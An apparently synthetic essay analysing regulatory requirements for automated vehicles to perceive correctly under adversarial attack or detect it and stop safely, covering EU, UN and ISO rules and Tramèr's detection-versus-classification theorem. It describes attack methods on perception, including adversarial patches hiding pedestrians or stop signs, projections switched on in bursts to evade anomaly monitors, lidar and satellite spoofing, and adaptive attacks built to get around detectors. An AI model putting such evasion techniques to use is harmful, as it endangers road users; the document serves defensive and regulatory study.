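# Attack detection and minimal-risk manoeuvres as a robustness requirement for automated vehicles

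## Correct perception, or detection and a safe response

An automated vehicle can drive without anyone steering, braking or watching the road. It must work out what surrounds it before it can plan any movement, and people outside the vehicle can interfere with that step. A sticker on a road sign, a projected picture or a well-timed laser pulse can make the vehicle miss an object that is there or register one that is not. Regulators can require the vehicle either to perceive correctly despite the attack or to detect the manipulation and move to a safer state, usually by stopping.

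### How a perception error reaches the brakes

Driving software works in stages. Cameras read signs and traffic lights, radar tracks nearby vehicles, lidar measures distances with pulses of light, and a satellite receiver gives the vehicle's position. A neural network, a program that learns its behaviour from examples, turns this data into a list of objects, each with a position, a label and a confidence score. A planner uses the list to choose a path and a speed, and a controller turns the plan into steering, acceleration and braking. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on perception, identifies the weak spot as each stage's reliance on correct output from the one before. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) adds that there is little or no human oversight between stages, so a perception error usually spreads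 to later ones.

An error caused by an attack can still disappear before it affects how the vehicle drives. Many vehicles combine several sensors (sensor fusion), and a correct lidar reading may override a false camera reading. In *SoK*, a separate review of 121 papers, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) traced attacks through the whole chain and concluded that a successful attack on one component does not guarantee harm on the road.

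The attacks themselves vary a good deal in cost and skill:

- An adversarial patch is a printed pattern, computed so that a neural network misreads whatever carries it. Pavlitska, Robb and colleagues (2025), in *Fool the Stoplight*, used patches placed under traffic lights to make a detector read red as green. In a test described in *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), an A4 sheet on a pedestrian's chest hid that person from a detector throughout a slow approach from 20 metres.
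- A projector can throw a similar pattern onto a sign, a road or another vehicle. Attackers can switch it on in short bursts to get past software that looks for anomalies.
- Lidar spoofing means firing laser pulses timed to look like genuine echoes. It can create a ghost vehicle or erase a real one, though Zhang and colleagues judge ghosts closer than 5 metres hard to produce against modern sensors.
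- Satellite spoofing means broadcasting forged signals, so that the vehicle computes the wrong position.
- Sound aimed at a camera can blur its image, and strong electromagnetic signals can distort or disable sensors.

Dede, Naydenov and colleagues warned EU policymakers in *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021) that none of this necessarily requires access to the vehicle's internal systems. The attacker does need some knowledge of the perception software. A threat model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, can change and wants. In a white-box threat model, the attacker knows the network completely. In a black-box threat model, the attacker knows only the network's inputs and outputs, or has only a similar public model to practise on. In an adaptive attack, the attacker also knows about the vehicle's attack detector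 and designs the attack to get around it.

### Two requirements and one stop sign

A correctness requirement means that perception must give the right output for every attack within a stated threat model. A detection requirement means that a vehicle under attack must either perceive correctly or raise an alarm in time and respond safely.

*Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2023) provides most of the figures needed to analyse a vehicle approaching a junction at 30 mph when the stop sign has an adversarial patch on it. Wang, Luo and colleagues filmed clean and patched stop signs from 45 metres down to 4, ran the footage through four object detectors, and fed the detection rates into a simulated vehicle with a tracker, a planner and a controller. At 30 mph the vehicle needed about 15 metres to stop. One of the detectors, YOLOv3,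 found the clean sign in 80% of frames at 20 to 25 metres but in only 12% at 25 to 30. A vehicle using YOLOv3 can therefore usually detect a clean sign and still stop only between about 25 and 15 metres away, a distance it covers in three quarters of a second. A detector that picked up the sign at 45 metres would extend that time to a little over two seconds.

The approach can end in four ways:

| Outcome | At the junction | Correctness requirement | Detection requirement |
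|---|---|---|---|
| Correct reading | The network finds the sign despite the patch; the vehicle stops at the line | Accepts | Accepts |
| Timely alarm | The network misses the sign, but a monitor flags manipulation with at least 15 metres left; the vehicle stops safely | Rejects | Accepts |
| Late alarm | The monitor flags manipulation at 8 metres; the vehicle brakes hard and crosses the line at about 20 mph | Rejects | Rejects |
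| Silent error | No sign, no alarm; the vehicle crosses at 30 mph | Rejects | Rejects |

The two rules differ only in that the detection requirement also accepts a timely alarm. Any vehicle that meets the correctness requirement therefore meets the detection requirement for the same threat model, but the reverse does not hold. The detection requirement also needs a limit on alarms when there is no attack. Without one, a vehicle that raised an alarm and stopped safely at every junction would pass, even though nobody could use it.

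Late alarms deserve their own row because lateness is easy to overlook in a laboratory. *Mitigation of Camouflaged Adversarial Attacks in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports a simulation in which altered stop signs delayed the automatic braking, and the car ran past the sign. The car braked late because it read the sign late, but it would need the same braking distance if a late alarm had caused the delay.

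The silent error is less likely than the headline figures for patches suggest. The most effective patch in the 2023 experiment hid the sign in 71% of frames, but none of the patches caused a stop-sign violation in the simulation at 25, 30 or 35 mph. They worked worst at the distances that mattered, so the system was always tracking the sign before the vehicle reached its braking distance. Patches later designed with the whole vehicle in mind raised the violation rate by around 70%.

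Tests on production cars gave similarly uneven results. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) drove four commercial car models past patched stop and speed-limit signs at 5 mph. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two hid the stop sign from one model in every run. A patch that fails on most cars may still be completely reliable on one, which is a problem for regulation based on average results.

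### What counts as a safe response

The usual response to an alarm is a minimal-risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle brings itself to a minimal-risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) originally defined that condition as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash. The 2026 UN rules call it a "mitigated risk condition". Draft guidance to those rules, listed by GlobalAutoRegs as *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, describes the end state as a full stop with the parking brake on, whether in the lane, on the shoulder, off the highway or in a parking spot.

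Those places are far from equally safe, and the stop-sign example makes the detection requirement look better than it is. A vehicle that suspects manipulation of a stop sign and stops at the line does what it should have done anyway. If the patch is on a speed-limit sign beside a fast road, the same reaction could leave the vehicle stationary in moving traffic.

Vehicles also make this manoeuvre for reasons unrelated to attacks, such as when heavy rain takes them outside their operational design domain (the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the automated driving system is designed to work). A patch on a sign generally leaves a vehicle inside its domain because it doesn't change the road, weather or speed, so a monitor that only checks the domain will miss it.

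Who acts on the alarm depends on the kind of system. With driver assistance, a human is in charge throughout and can see the real sign even if the system misreads it. Some automated systems drive by themselves but rely on a fallback user, a person who must take over on request, while others have no such person. A proposal from the engineering body SAE, listed as GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), would have both kinds of automated system aim to stop in a safe location after leaving their domain. A fallback user hardly helps with the patched stop sign, because nobody can put down a phone, understand the scene and brake within three quarters of a second. The vehicle has to start braking by itself whether or not it has a fallback user. A remote operator can't take over either under the 2022 EU text, which allows them to request a minimal-risk manoeuvre but not to drive.

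### Counting alarms

Three quantities describe how well an alarm works. The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm within the time limit. The false alarm rate is the number of alarms per hour or per kilometre driven while nobody is manipulating perception. Time to alarm is the delay from the first harmful perception error to the alarm. Identifying that first error takes some judgement. YOLOv3 missed even the clean sign in a fifth of frames at 20 to 25 metres, so one missed frame can't count as harmful by itself. A usable rule has to specify how long an error must last before it counts.

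A detection rate is hard to interpret unless its unit is stated. Researchers often count single camera frames, but passengers care about the encounter, meaning one complete approach to and passage of the attacked sign. At 30 frames a second, the three-quarter-second window holds about 22 frames. Suppose a monitor flags 10% of attacked frames and one flag triggers an alarm. If the frames are independent, the chance of an alarm is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90% per encounter. But successive frames show the same patch from almost the same angle, so they may not be independent. If the monitor flags every frame for one patch in ten and no frames for the other nine, the rate per encounter is 10%. The per-frame rate is the same in both cases, so only testing whole encounters can distinguish them.

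False alarms add up in the same way. A monitor that wrongly flags one clean frame in 10,000 would raise about eleven false alarms an hour if every flag triggered an alarm. Waiting for several flags in a row reduces that number but uses up some of the three quarters of a second.

Attack success has the same problem. In three of the four cars that Wang, Xie and colleagues tested, the system stored a detected sign until the car had passed it, even if the sign had been out of view for a minute. A patch meant to hide a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the system might otherwise detect the sign, while a patch meant to fake one has to work only once. An attack that succeeds in half of all frames can therefore fail every time it is used to hide a sign and succeed every time it is used to fake one.

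### Why regulators might prefer detection, and why they might be wrong

The simplest argument for the detection requirement is that it accepts everything the correctness requirement accepts, and also accepts detecting the attack and responding safely. This extra option looks valuable because correct perception under attack is hard to achieve. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*, attacked the network that OpenPilot, a driver-assistance system, uses to judge the distance to the car in front. Their strongest attack produced an average error of 34 metres when that car was within 20 metres. Randomly resizing and padding the images cut the error to 5 metres. At 60 to 80 metres, however, the same defence turned an error of 8 metres into one of 21 metres in the opposite direction. To meet a correctness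 requirement, a manufacturer would need a defence without such side effects against every attack in the threat model.

Detection also fits the way vehicles already deal with faults. Manufacturers seeking EU approval must describe their fallback strategy for failures, including the minimal-risk manoeuvre. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop sign detection is never perfect and signs sometimes go missing, so designers have to make the vehicle safe without a correct reading. A safe response is therefore necessary whether or not anyone attacks.

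Attacks resemble faults in the response they require, but they are harder to detect. A dead camera is fairly easy to recognise. A network processing an image of a patched sign has no broken part and may return a wrong answer with high confidence. Some other mechanism has to detect the attack, and an adaptive attacker can target that too. Detection may therefore be no easier than correct perception, which theoretical work on the link between the two tasks treats as a serious possibility. If so, allowing detection and a safe response as an alternative to correct perception makes the requirement little easier to meet in practice.

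Stops also do harm, because any false alarm can leave a stationary vehicle where other drivers don't expect one. Vehicles will almost certainly spend far more hours driving without an attack than under one, so a monitor that prevents crashes at the rare junction with an adversarial patch could still make driving less safe overall.

Some attackers may want the vehicle to stop. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) describes pedestrians wearing T-shirt patches that a car's perception system detects as a stop sign. When the car is moving at walking pace, they can keep up with it so that the patch stays in view for longer. The car did not always stop, even when its network detected the sign often. A requirement to detect attacks could make it easier for these attackers to stop the car, because a crude pattern that would never pass for a stop sign might still set off the alarm. Making the monitor more sensitive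 to skilful patches would also increase the number of crude patterns that trigger it.

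## What vehicle rules and published proposals ask for

EU and UN rules in force require automated vehicles to diagnose their own faults, to stop safely when they can no longer drive, and to resist hacking, but none expressly requires a vehicle to detect that someone has altered its surroundings. A stop sign with a patch stuck on it breaks nothing in the vehicle and gives nobody access to its electronics, so it may fall outside both the rules on faults and the rules on hacking. How many such attacks the rules miss depends on a few definitions. Regulators could interpret some of these broadly enough to cover attacks, but would have to amend others.

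### The EU rules for driverless vehicles

Annex II of the European Commission's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles covers fault detection, the minimal-risk manoeuvre and cybersecurity. The regulation governs type approval, in which an authority certifies a vehicle model before it goes on sale. It applies to vehicles that drive themselves within a predefined area, along a predefined route, or while parking.

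Point 4 of the annex requires the driving system to detect and respond to "malfunctioning behaviour", diagnose its own faults and failures, and evaluate whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a failure prevents it from driving, it must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre.

The definitions can be read two ways in the case of the patched stop sign. A fault is an abnormal hardware or software condition that can cause a failure. A failure occurs when a fault stops a component from behaving as intended. The camera works and the network runs the code the manufacturer installed, so there is no fault or failure, and therefore no duty to stop. But "malfunctioning behaviour" also includes behaviour the designers did not intend, which arguably covers a network that was designed to find stop signs and misses one. An approval authority could defend that reading, although a manufacturer would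 reply that everything else in point 4 concerns broken components. Even on that reading, the vehicle must only "respond", because the duty to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre still depends on a failure. Adding manipulated input as a trigger for that duty would make clear that the manoeuvre is required.

Other parts of the annex look more like a correctness requirement. Point 1 requires the vehicle to detect and respond appropriately to traffic signs and to obey traffic rules, with no exception for signs that someone has tampered with. A vehicle that drives past the patched stop sign without stopping breaks both duties. The test scenarios, which cover "reasonably foreseeable" situations, determine whether anyone discovers this failure before approval. After years of published attacks, an authority could easily argue that patches are foreseeable. However, the definition of critical scenarios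 mentions heavy rain, glare, human factors and miscommunication, but not sabotage.

Point 7 covers safety more generally, including hazards from missed detections when the system has no fault. The manufacturer's safety analysis must therefore cover a missed stop sign, whatever caused the miss. But the manufacturer only has to show "an acceptable degree of consideration" and sets its own acceptance criteria. Point 7 does not require an alarm while the vehicle is driving.

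The operational design domain could be used to create a detection requirement without any change in the law. Manufacturers define the domain themselves, and its conditions can include the presence or absence of particular road features. If a manufacturer listed unaltered road signs as a condition, point 3 would require the vehicle to detect when a sign had been altered and perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre. But manufacturers have little reason to add this condition, and an authority that accepted it would also be accepting that the vehicle need not read altered signs.

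Point 5 describes the manoeuvre in terms that a new requirement could largely reuse. The vehicle must come to a standstill in the safest possible place, given the traffic and the road, while aiming to keep deceleration to 4 m/s² or less. It must also warn its occupants and other road users. Two details work badly under attack:

- The exception for harder braking applies to severe failures, so a vehicle stopping because of manipulation can't clearly rely on it.
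- The vehicle may leave its minimal-risk condition only after self-checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone. A patch on a sign is still there after the vehicle stops. Read literally, the rule could strand the vehicle until someone removes the patch, although an operator may ask it to creep to a better place nearby at up to 6 km/h.

The annex also requires the vehicle to record each minimal-risk manoeuvre, with its reason, position and time. Investigators could use these records to count stops that followed an attack alarm. The timestamps are too coarse to measure time to alarm, because they need only be accurate to within one second and the vehicle had three quarters of a second in the case of the patched stop sign. Many false alarms could also go uncounted, because the annex doesn't list alarms that led to no manoeuvre among the events to record.

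On security, point 8.1 requires manufacturers to protect the driving system from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation 155, but an attacker can stick a patch on a public road sign without accessing that system.

The March 2026 amendment, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), left Annex II unchanged but revised some definitions and added an annex on automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at no more than 30 km/h. The new annex requires any information the parking system relies on from outside the vehicle to be secure. The regulation gives localisation markers as an example of the external infrastructure such a system may use, so this requirement seems to cover a forged marker on a garage wall. Approval authorities set the pass and fail criteria for the parking tests and can demand extra scenarios. They could therefore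 include forged markers in the tests without new legislation.

The parking annex also has a rule for alarms that clear quickly. If a vehicle appears to have left its operational design domain only because of a brief location error, it can continue its trip once it has confirmed that it is still inside.

### Cybersecurity rules

The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) issues the UN's vehicle regulations, which many countries outside Europe also apply. *UN Regulation No. 155* (2025) requires manufacturers to run a management system for cyber risks and to implement measures that "detect and prevent cyber-attacks" against vehicles of each type. Out of context, the quoted phrase sounds like a detection requirement.

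The rest of the regulation points to slower detection. Manufacturers must monitor their vehicles continually after sale, deal with threats within a "reasonable timeframe" and report to the authority at least once a year. This suits a software flaw that engineers can fix across a fleet, but it is too slow to help a vehicle 15 metres from a junction. The regulation doesn't link detection to any manoeuvre or define a cyberattack. It defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components. Whether that covers an attack that uses a road sign is arguable, because the sign is not such a component but the camera pointed at it is.

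An annex lists threats and the mitigation that manufacturers should apply to each. The attacks described earlier match the list unevenly:

| Attack | Nearest entry in the threat list | Listed mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Forged satellite signals | Spoofed messages, including satellite navigation messages | Verify that messages are authentic and intact |
| Laser pulses fired at a lidar | Interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors | Security controls on systems with remote access |
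| Tampering with a sensor on the vehicle | Manipulation of the information a sensor collects, for example with a magnet | Prevent and detect unauthorised access |
| Patch on a sign, or projected picture | None | None |

The annex's mitigations fit these attacks even less well than its threats do. A vehicle can check the digital signature on a message, but a road sign doesn't have one, and an attacker with a laser needs no remote access. The most relevant advice is to compare data from different sources to counter manipulation of sensors, but it appears under a different threat, tampering with vehicle data to evade monitoring. In a supplement listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R155* (2023), regulators revisited the examples of spoofing. The current regulation incorporates that supplement and still mentions neither altered signs nor projections.

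The regulation can still cover adversarial patches indirectly. Manufacturers must assess all relevant risks, including those missing from the list, and protect the vehicle against the risks they identify. If the listed mitigation doesn't work, they must find another. Authorities must refuse approval if the risk assessment is not exhaustive, so an authority could turn down a manufacturer that ignored patches. Before granting its first approval, an authority must also tell its counterparts, through a shared database, what minimum performance levels it applies. These could include a minimum detection rate, and the other authorities would have 14 days to comment. An authority could therefore set a rate without an amendment to the regulation, although different authorities might choose different rates.

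UNECE's *UN Regulation No 157* (2021) covers automated lane keeping, in which the system has primary control of the car for extended periods. It requires self-checks for failures, a request that the driver take over, and a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. Its broad cybersecurity clause requires that cyberattacks not adversely affect the system's effectiveness, which on its own would be a correctness requirement with no threat model. But manufacturers demonstrate compliance by meeting Regulation 155, so in practice the clause adds little to that regulation's duties.

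### The EU AI Act

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is closer to a detection requirement than any of these vehicle rules. It requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter the systems' outputs, and it mentions adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make a model err. Where appropriate, the provider must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks. The article also mentions backup and fail-safe plans as ways to make systems robust. It sets no detection rate or time limit, and "where appropriate" gives providers some room to choose prevention over detection.

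Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles, however, because the Act exempts products covered by EU type-approval law from most of its provisions. The Commission must take the requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it writes rules on automated vehicles under Article 11 of Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the EU's general vehicle safety law. The 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles is based on that article. The next revision of that regulation is therefore an obvious opportunity to bring attack detection into vehicle law, although the Commission would only have to consider the requirements, not apply them. The March 2026 amendment had the same legal basis, but it came before most of the AI Act applied, and its recitals don't mention the Act.

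### The UN rules of June 2026

The UN adopted a Global Technical Regulation on automated driving systems, now number 26, on 24 June 2026 (Gardner, 2026, *UN automated driving regulation*). Draft UN Regulation 185 shares its technical foundation but has a different legal effect.

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) notified the parties to the 1958 agreement on vehicle regulations, who have until 30 January 2027 to object. Unless more than one-fifth object, the regulation takes effect for every party that has neither objected nor opted out. Global Technical Regulation 26 comes under a separate 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States and China. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describes such regulations as non-binding templates. According to *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New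 United Nations Global* (2026), from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, each country should then start incorporating all or part of the text into its own rules or give written notice of why it can't.

Both regulations rely heavily on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the driving system is free from unreasonable risk. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calls this the "center of gravity" of the draft global regulation. Japan's representative told the UN forum in March that the drafts rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A universal detection rate would fit poorly with this approach, but a manufacturer could include a detection rate in its own safety case, and an authority could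 challenge it.

Inside Global Tech describes the safety benchmark as a competent and careful human driver. Such a driver would usually read the patched stop sign easily, so the benchmark's strictness depends on how the manufacturer makes the comparison. If it compares individual encounters, it has to explain why the vehicle needed an alarm where a person would have read the sign. A vehicle with no defence against patches could still have a lower total crash risk than the human driver if attacks are rare, and would then do better in a comparison of total risk.

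#### Faults, fallback and reporting

Paragraph 6.1.4.2 of the new rules concerns "faults, malfunctions, and abnormalities", and "abnormalities" could be read to include a misread sign. A guidance proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs would treat the three terms as one and apply them to any failure in the system's capability to drive within its operational design domain. That is broader than the EU's definition of a failure, which requires a fault. The proposal then identifies three kinds of issue, but manipulated surroundings are not among them: warning signals from other vehicle systems, faults that a driver would notice without a warning signal, and faults within the driving system itself. Adding manipulated surroundings to the guidance would close much of the gap, though a manufacturer could dispute guidance more easily than a binding requirement.

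When a system fails, the vehicle falls back to a mitigated risk condition. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, explains that the vehicle must reach this condition by itself if the system relies on a fallback user who does not respond. A UK paper from September 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), raises open questions about the condition and discusses why a vehicle might enter it: collisions, faults, remote termination, leaving the operational design domain and failed handovers to the user. An attack alarm would be a natural addition to this list.

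The amount of fallback testing is also largely a matter of judgement. A guidance proposal from the European Commission, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, encourages manufacturers to explain which test scenarios they chose and why they chose that many. It drops earlier references to statistical methods for deciding sample size. A regulator who wants a reliable detection rate would need to restore something similar.

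AUTOCRYPT describes the new framework as consistent with Regulation 155 on cybersecurity, which suggests that it inherits the same uncertainty about patches and projections. Draft guidance on reporting makes the problem worse. Of two proposals listed by GlobalAutoRegs, one would require manufacturers to report any cybersecurity threat to a safety-relevant control unit (an on-board computer), and the other covers system failures such as hardware faults, lost redundancy and reduced computing capability. A patched sign doesn't threaten a control unit or break hardware. If it causes no crash, the manufacturer may have nothing to report, and regulators will struggle to learn how common such attacks are.

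These proposals are part of a guidance and interpretation document that sets explanations and examples beside the regulatory text. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), the draft covers performance in nominal, critical and failure situations. The EU annex uses the same division, and in both documents attacks do not clearly fit any of the categories. The drafters prepared a version for a UN session in September 2026 and still had change requests on their agenda in October.

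#### What could change next

The UN group has begun planning a second phase of work, and a new workshop on implementation can propose amendments. Two of the October papers that GlobalAutoRegs summarises are relevant to a detection requirement. Japan proposed examining "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions. Such a model may not produce a separate list of objects for a monitor to check, so a requirement based on errors in that list would be hard to apply. The Netherlands proposed regulating AI through manufacturers' organisational processes, partly to avoid AI test procedures specific to each product. This could require manufacturers to consider attacks, but it would make a common detection test hard to include.

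China published a mandatory standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The standard requires a vehicle to perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre if a fallback user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes during it. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and taking comments until 31 July 2027. Its list of possible chapters includes safety cases, system capabilities and testing, but not cybersecurity or manipulated perception.

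### Engineering standards

Standards bodies divide the subject much as regulators do. ISO 26262 covers faults in electrical and electronic systems, and ISO/SAE 21434 covers cybersecurity engineering. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when a system works as designed but the design is not good enough, such as a camera that misses a pedestrian in low sun. A patched sign exposes this kind of weakness, but ISO 21448 leaves deliberate attacks to the cybersecurity standard, and engineers applying that standard tend to look for intruders in the vehicle's electronics.

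ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, extends the safety standards to AI components. It treats monitoring during operation as one way to control errors in a component's output, so it is a reasonable basis for specifying a monitor. ISO/TS 5083 is broader. BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems* describes it as guidance on design, testing and post-deployment activities for automated driving systems that also "outlines cybersecurity considerations". The US standard UL 4600 requires a safety case and indicators that track whether the case's assumptions still hold once vehicles are on the road. A manufacturer could use the rate of attack alarms as one of these indicators. UL 4600 deliberately sets no pass/fail thresholds for performance, and the three ISO documents on design weaknesses, AI and automated driving don't prescribe a detection rate for attacks either.

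### Proposals for detecting attacks and responding safely

The 2021 report to EU policymakers by Dede and colleagues, from the EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre, is the most direct institutional treatment of attacks on automated driving. It recommends regular security assessments of AI components throughout their lifetime, so that the vehicle behaves correctly when it meets malicious attacks or unexpected situations. This is closer to a requirement for correct behaviour than to one for detecting attacks and performing a minimal-risk manoeuvre. The report also calls for better preparation for security incidents, but mainly by companies, rather than for vehicles that react within a second.

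*Safety First for Automated Driving*, a 2019 white paper by eleven companies including BMW, Intel and Volkswagen, comes closer to a requirement for detection and a safe response. One of its principles is that the driving system must recognise its limits and react to minimise the risk. Another is that manufacturers must protect the system from security threats. Applying the first principle to security threats would require the system to detect attacks, since a network under attack has reached a limit that the system needs to recognise. The white paper became the basis of an ISO technical report, which ISO/TS 5083 has since replaced.

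Neither proposal gives a detection rate, a maximum false alarm rate or a time to alarm for manipulated perception. Anyone drafting a numerical requirement therefore has to derive the figures from experiments and from the harm that missed attacks and unnecessary stops cause.

Regulators already use detection statistics for ordinary crashes. In October 2026 the European Commission presented the UN group with tests of warning indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. GlobalAutoRegs reports that distance to the vehicle in front had an area under the curve of 0.883, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Given one crash and one stretch of normal driving, the indicator would pick out the crash about 88% of the time. Regulators could score attack monitors in the same way, but the score averages over every possible alarm threshold. A vehicle on the road has to use a particular threshold,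 which determines how many attacks it misses and how often it stops when there is no attack.

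## Whether detecting an attack is easier than seeing correctly

The case for a detection requirement rests largely on the idea that detecting an attack is easier than seeing correctly despite it. Tramèr (2022) gave a reason to doubt this in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, by proving that a good detector with few false alarms can be turned into a classifier that sees correctly under attacks half as large. Detection could still be somewhat easier under this proof, and how much easier depends mainly on what the attacker can change and how many false alarms the rule allows.

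### Turning a detector into a classifier

A classifier assigns a label, such as "stop sign", to every input. A detector, in Tramèr's sense, is a classifier that may also reject an input, which amounts to raising an alarm. Let x be a clean input (one that nobody has manipulated), y its true label, and d a measure of the distance between inputs, such as the largest change to any pixel. The two tasks then have these error rates:

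- A classifier f fails on x at distance ε if f(x̂) ≠ y for some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε. Its robust error is the share of clean inputs on which it fails.
- A detector g fails on x at distance ε if g(x) ≠ y, or if it accepts some x̂ with d(x, x̂) ≤ ε and gives it a label other than y. Its robust error is again the share of clean inputs on which it fails.

If the detector rejects an input, that counts as an error only when the input has not been manipulated. This rule serves the same purpose as the limit on false alarms in a detection requirement.

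Suppose a detector has a robust error of 10% at distance ε. Tramèr uses it to build a classifier with a robust error of at most 10% at distance ε/2. Given an input x̂, which may or may not be manipulated, the classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on x̂. If it accepts, output its label.
2. If it rejects, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
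3. If there is no such input, output a random label.

This works for the 90% of clean inputs on which the detector does not fail. Suppose an attacker moves one of these inputs, x, by up to ε/2 to x̂. If the detector accepts x̂, the label is right, because x̂ is within ε of x. If the detector rejects x̂, the search must succeed, because the detector accepts x, which lies within ε/2 of x̂.

The search might find another accepted input x′ first, but the classifier will still output y. The distance from x to x′ is at most the distance from x to x̂ plus the distance from x̂ to x′, which is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε, and the detector gives the right label to every input it accepts within ε of x.

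False alarms affect only one step of the proof. If the detector rejects x itself, the search may not find an accepted input, or the label may be wrong. A detector that rejects half of all clean images therefore implies little about correct perception, whereas rejecting one clean frame in 10,000 barely weakens the result. So the theorem is strongest for detectors with very few false alarms, the only kind that a vehicle could use on the road.

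The same relationship exists in error-correcting codes, where a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many. Tramèr also shows the reverse, building a detector that is robust at ε from a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The detector rejects any input within ε/2 of one that the classifier labels differently, which can cause false alarms. If the classifier is robust on 60% of clean inputs, the detector may fail on up to 40% of them even when nobody is attacking.

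No vehicle could carry out the search in step 2. A patch of 32 by 32 pixels can hold about 10⁷³⁹⁸ different patterns, and there is no efficient way to find one that a neural network will accept. Detection could therefore still require less computation than robust classification. Tramèr doubts that this helps much, because the constructed classifier needs no more training data than the detector, and the evidence suggests that robust classifiers are limited more by a shortage of data than by a shortage of computing power. This argument is empirical, though, and Tramèr leaves the question open.

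Theorists have shown that, for some tasks, a classifier must give up accuracy on clean inputs to become robust. The theorem implies that a classifier that may abstain faces the same trade-off against attacks twice as large. Results on how much training data robustness requires carry over with the same factor of two.

### Patches, sensors and past frames

Tramèr did not extend the theorem to adversarial patches because the usual measure of a patch, the number of adjoining pixels it changes, is not a proper distance. Two small stickers at opposite edges of a sign are each a small change, but a single region containing both covers most of the sign. The step in the proof that adds two distances therefore fails.

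Counting patches instead of pixels repairs the proof. Let the distance between two images be the smallest number of patch-sized regions that together contain every difference between them. If x and x̂ differ within one region, and x̂ and x′ differ within one region, then x and x′ differ within at most two. The proof then holds for ε = 2, so a detector that withstands changes in any two patch-sized regions implies a classifier that withstands changes in one. When the detector rejects a patched sign, the classifier tries every pattern in every patch-sized region until the detector accepts the result. The original sign is among the candidates, and every candidate differs from it in at most two regions.

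A detector that withstands only one patch does not imply such a classifier, so a vehicle may be able to meet a detection requirement even where it cannot classify correctly. Suppose the speed-limit signs for 30 and 80 differ only in the first digit, and a patch is large enough to cover it. If an attacker prints a perfect 8 over the 3, no method that uses only the sign can detect the change, let alone correct it. Now suppose the road authority also gives each speed limit its own border pattern, placed so that one patch cannot cover both the digit and the border. The attacker can still produce a sign with the digit 8 and the border for 30. A detector can flag the mismatch, but no classifier can determine whether the attacker changed the digit or the border. If the signs also differed in a third place, the vehicle could read the sign correctly from the two features that still agreed.

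Adding sensors helps in the same way as making signs more different from each other. Suppose an attacker can corrupt up to k sources of information and the rest give the right answer. The vehicle then needs k + 1 sources to notice a disagreement and 2k + 1 to find the right answer by majority. With a camera and a map, it can detect an attack if one of them may be wrong, but it needs a third source to correct the error.

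That calculation assumes that the designer doesn't know which source is under attack, but the threat model often specifies this. Someone who sticks a patch on a stop sign hasn't altered the vehicle's stored map, so if the map is accurate, the vehicle can stop where the map shows a stop sign. In that case, the limit on what the attacker can alter makes correct perception possible as well as detection, and an alarm adds little. In practice, the sources are also less capable than the calculation assumes. Lidar can't read a printed speed limit, maps go out of date, and a disagreement caused by an ordinary error looks much like one caused by an attacker.

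Past frames help less than their number suggests, since a patch stuck to a sign appears in all of them. They are more useful against a projector that someone switches on after the vehicle has seen the sign. But a vehicle that remembers the sign can keep obeying it, so here too the earlier frames help it correct the error as well as detect the attack. The theorem still applies if the input is all the sensor data and frames from an encounter rather than a single image.

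### Detectors that failed against adaptive attacks

Experiments give little support to the idea that detection is easy. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner tested ten detectors from seven papers and found a way past every one. They used handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and their attacks made small changes across the whole image instead of adding a patch. They considered an attacker who doesn't know about the detector, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows how it works but has no access to the trained version.

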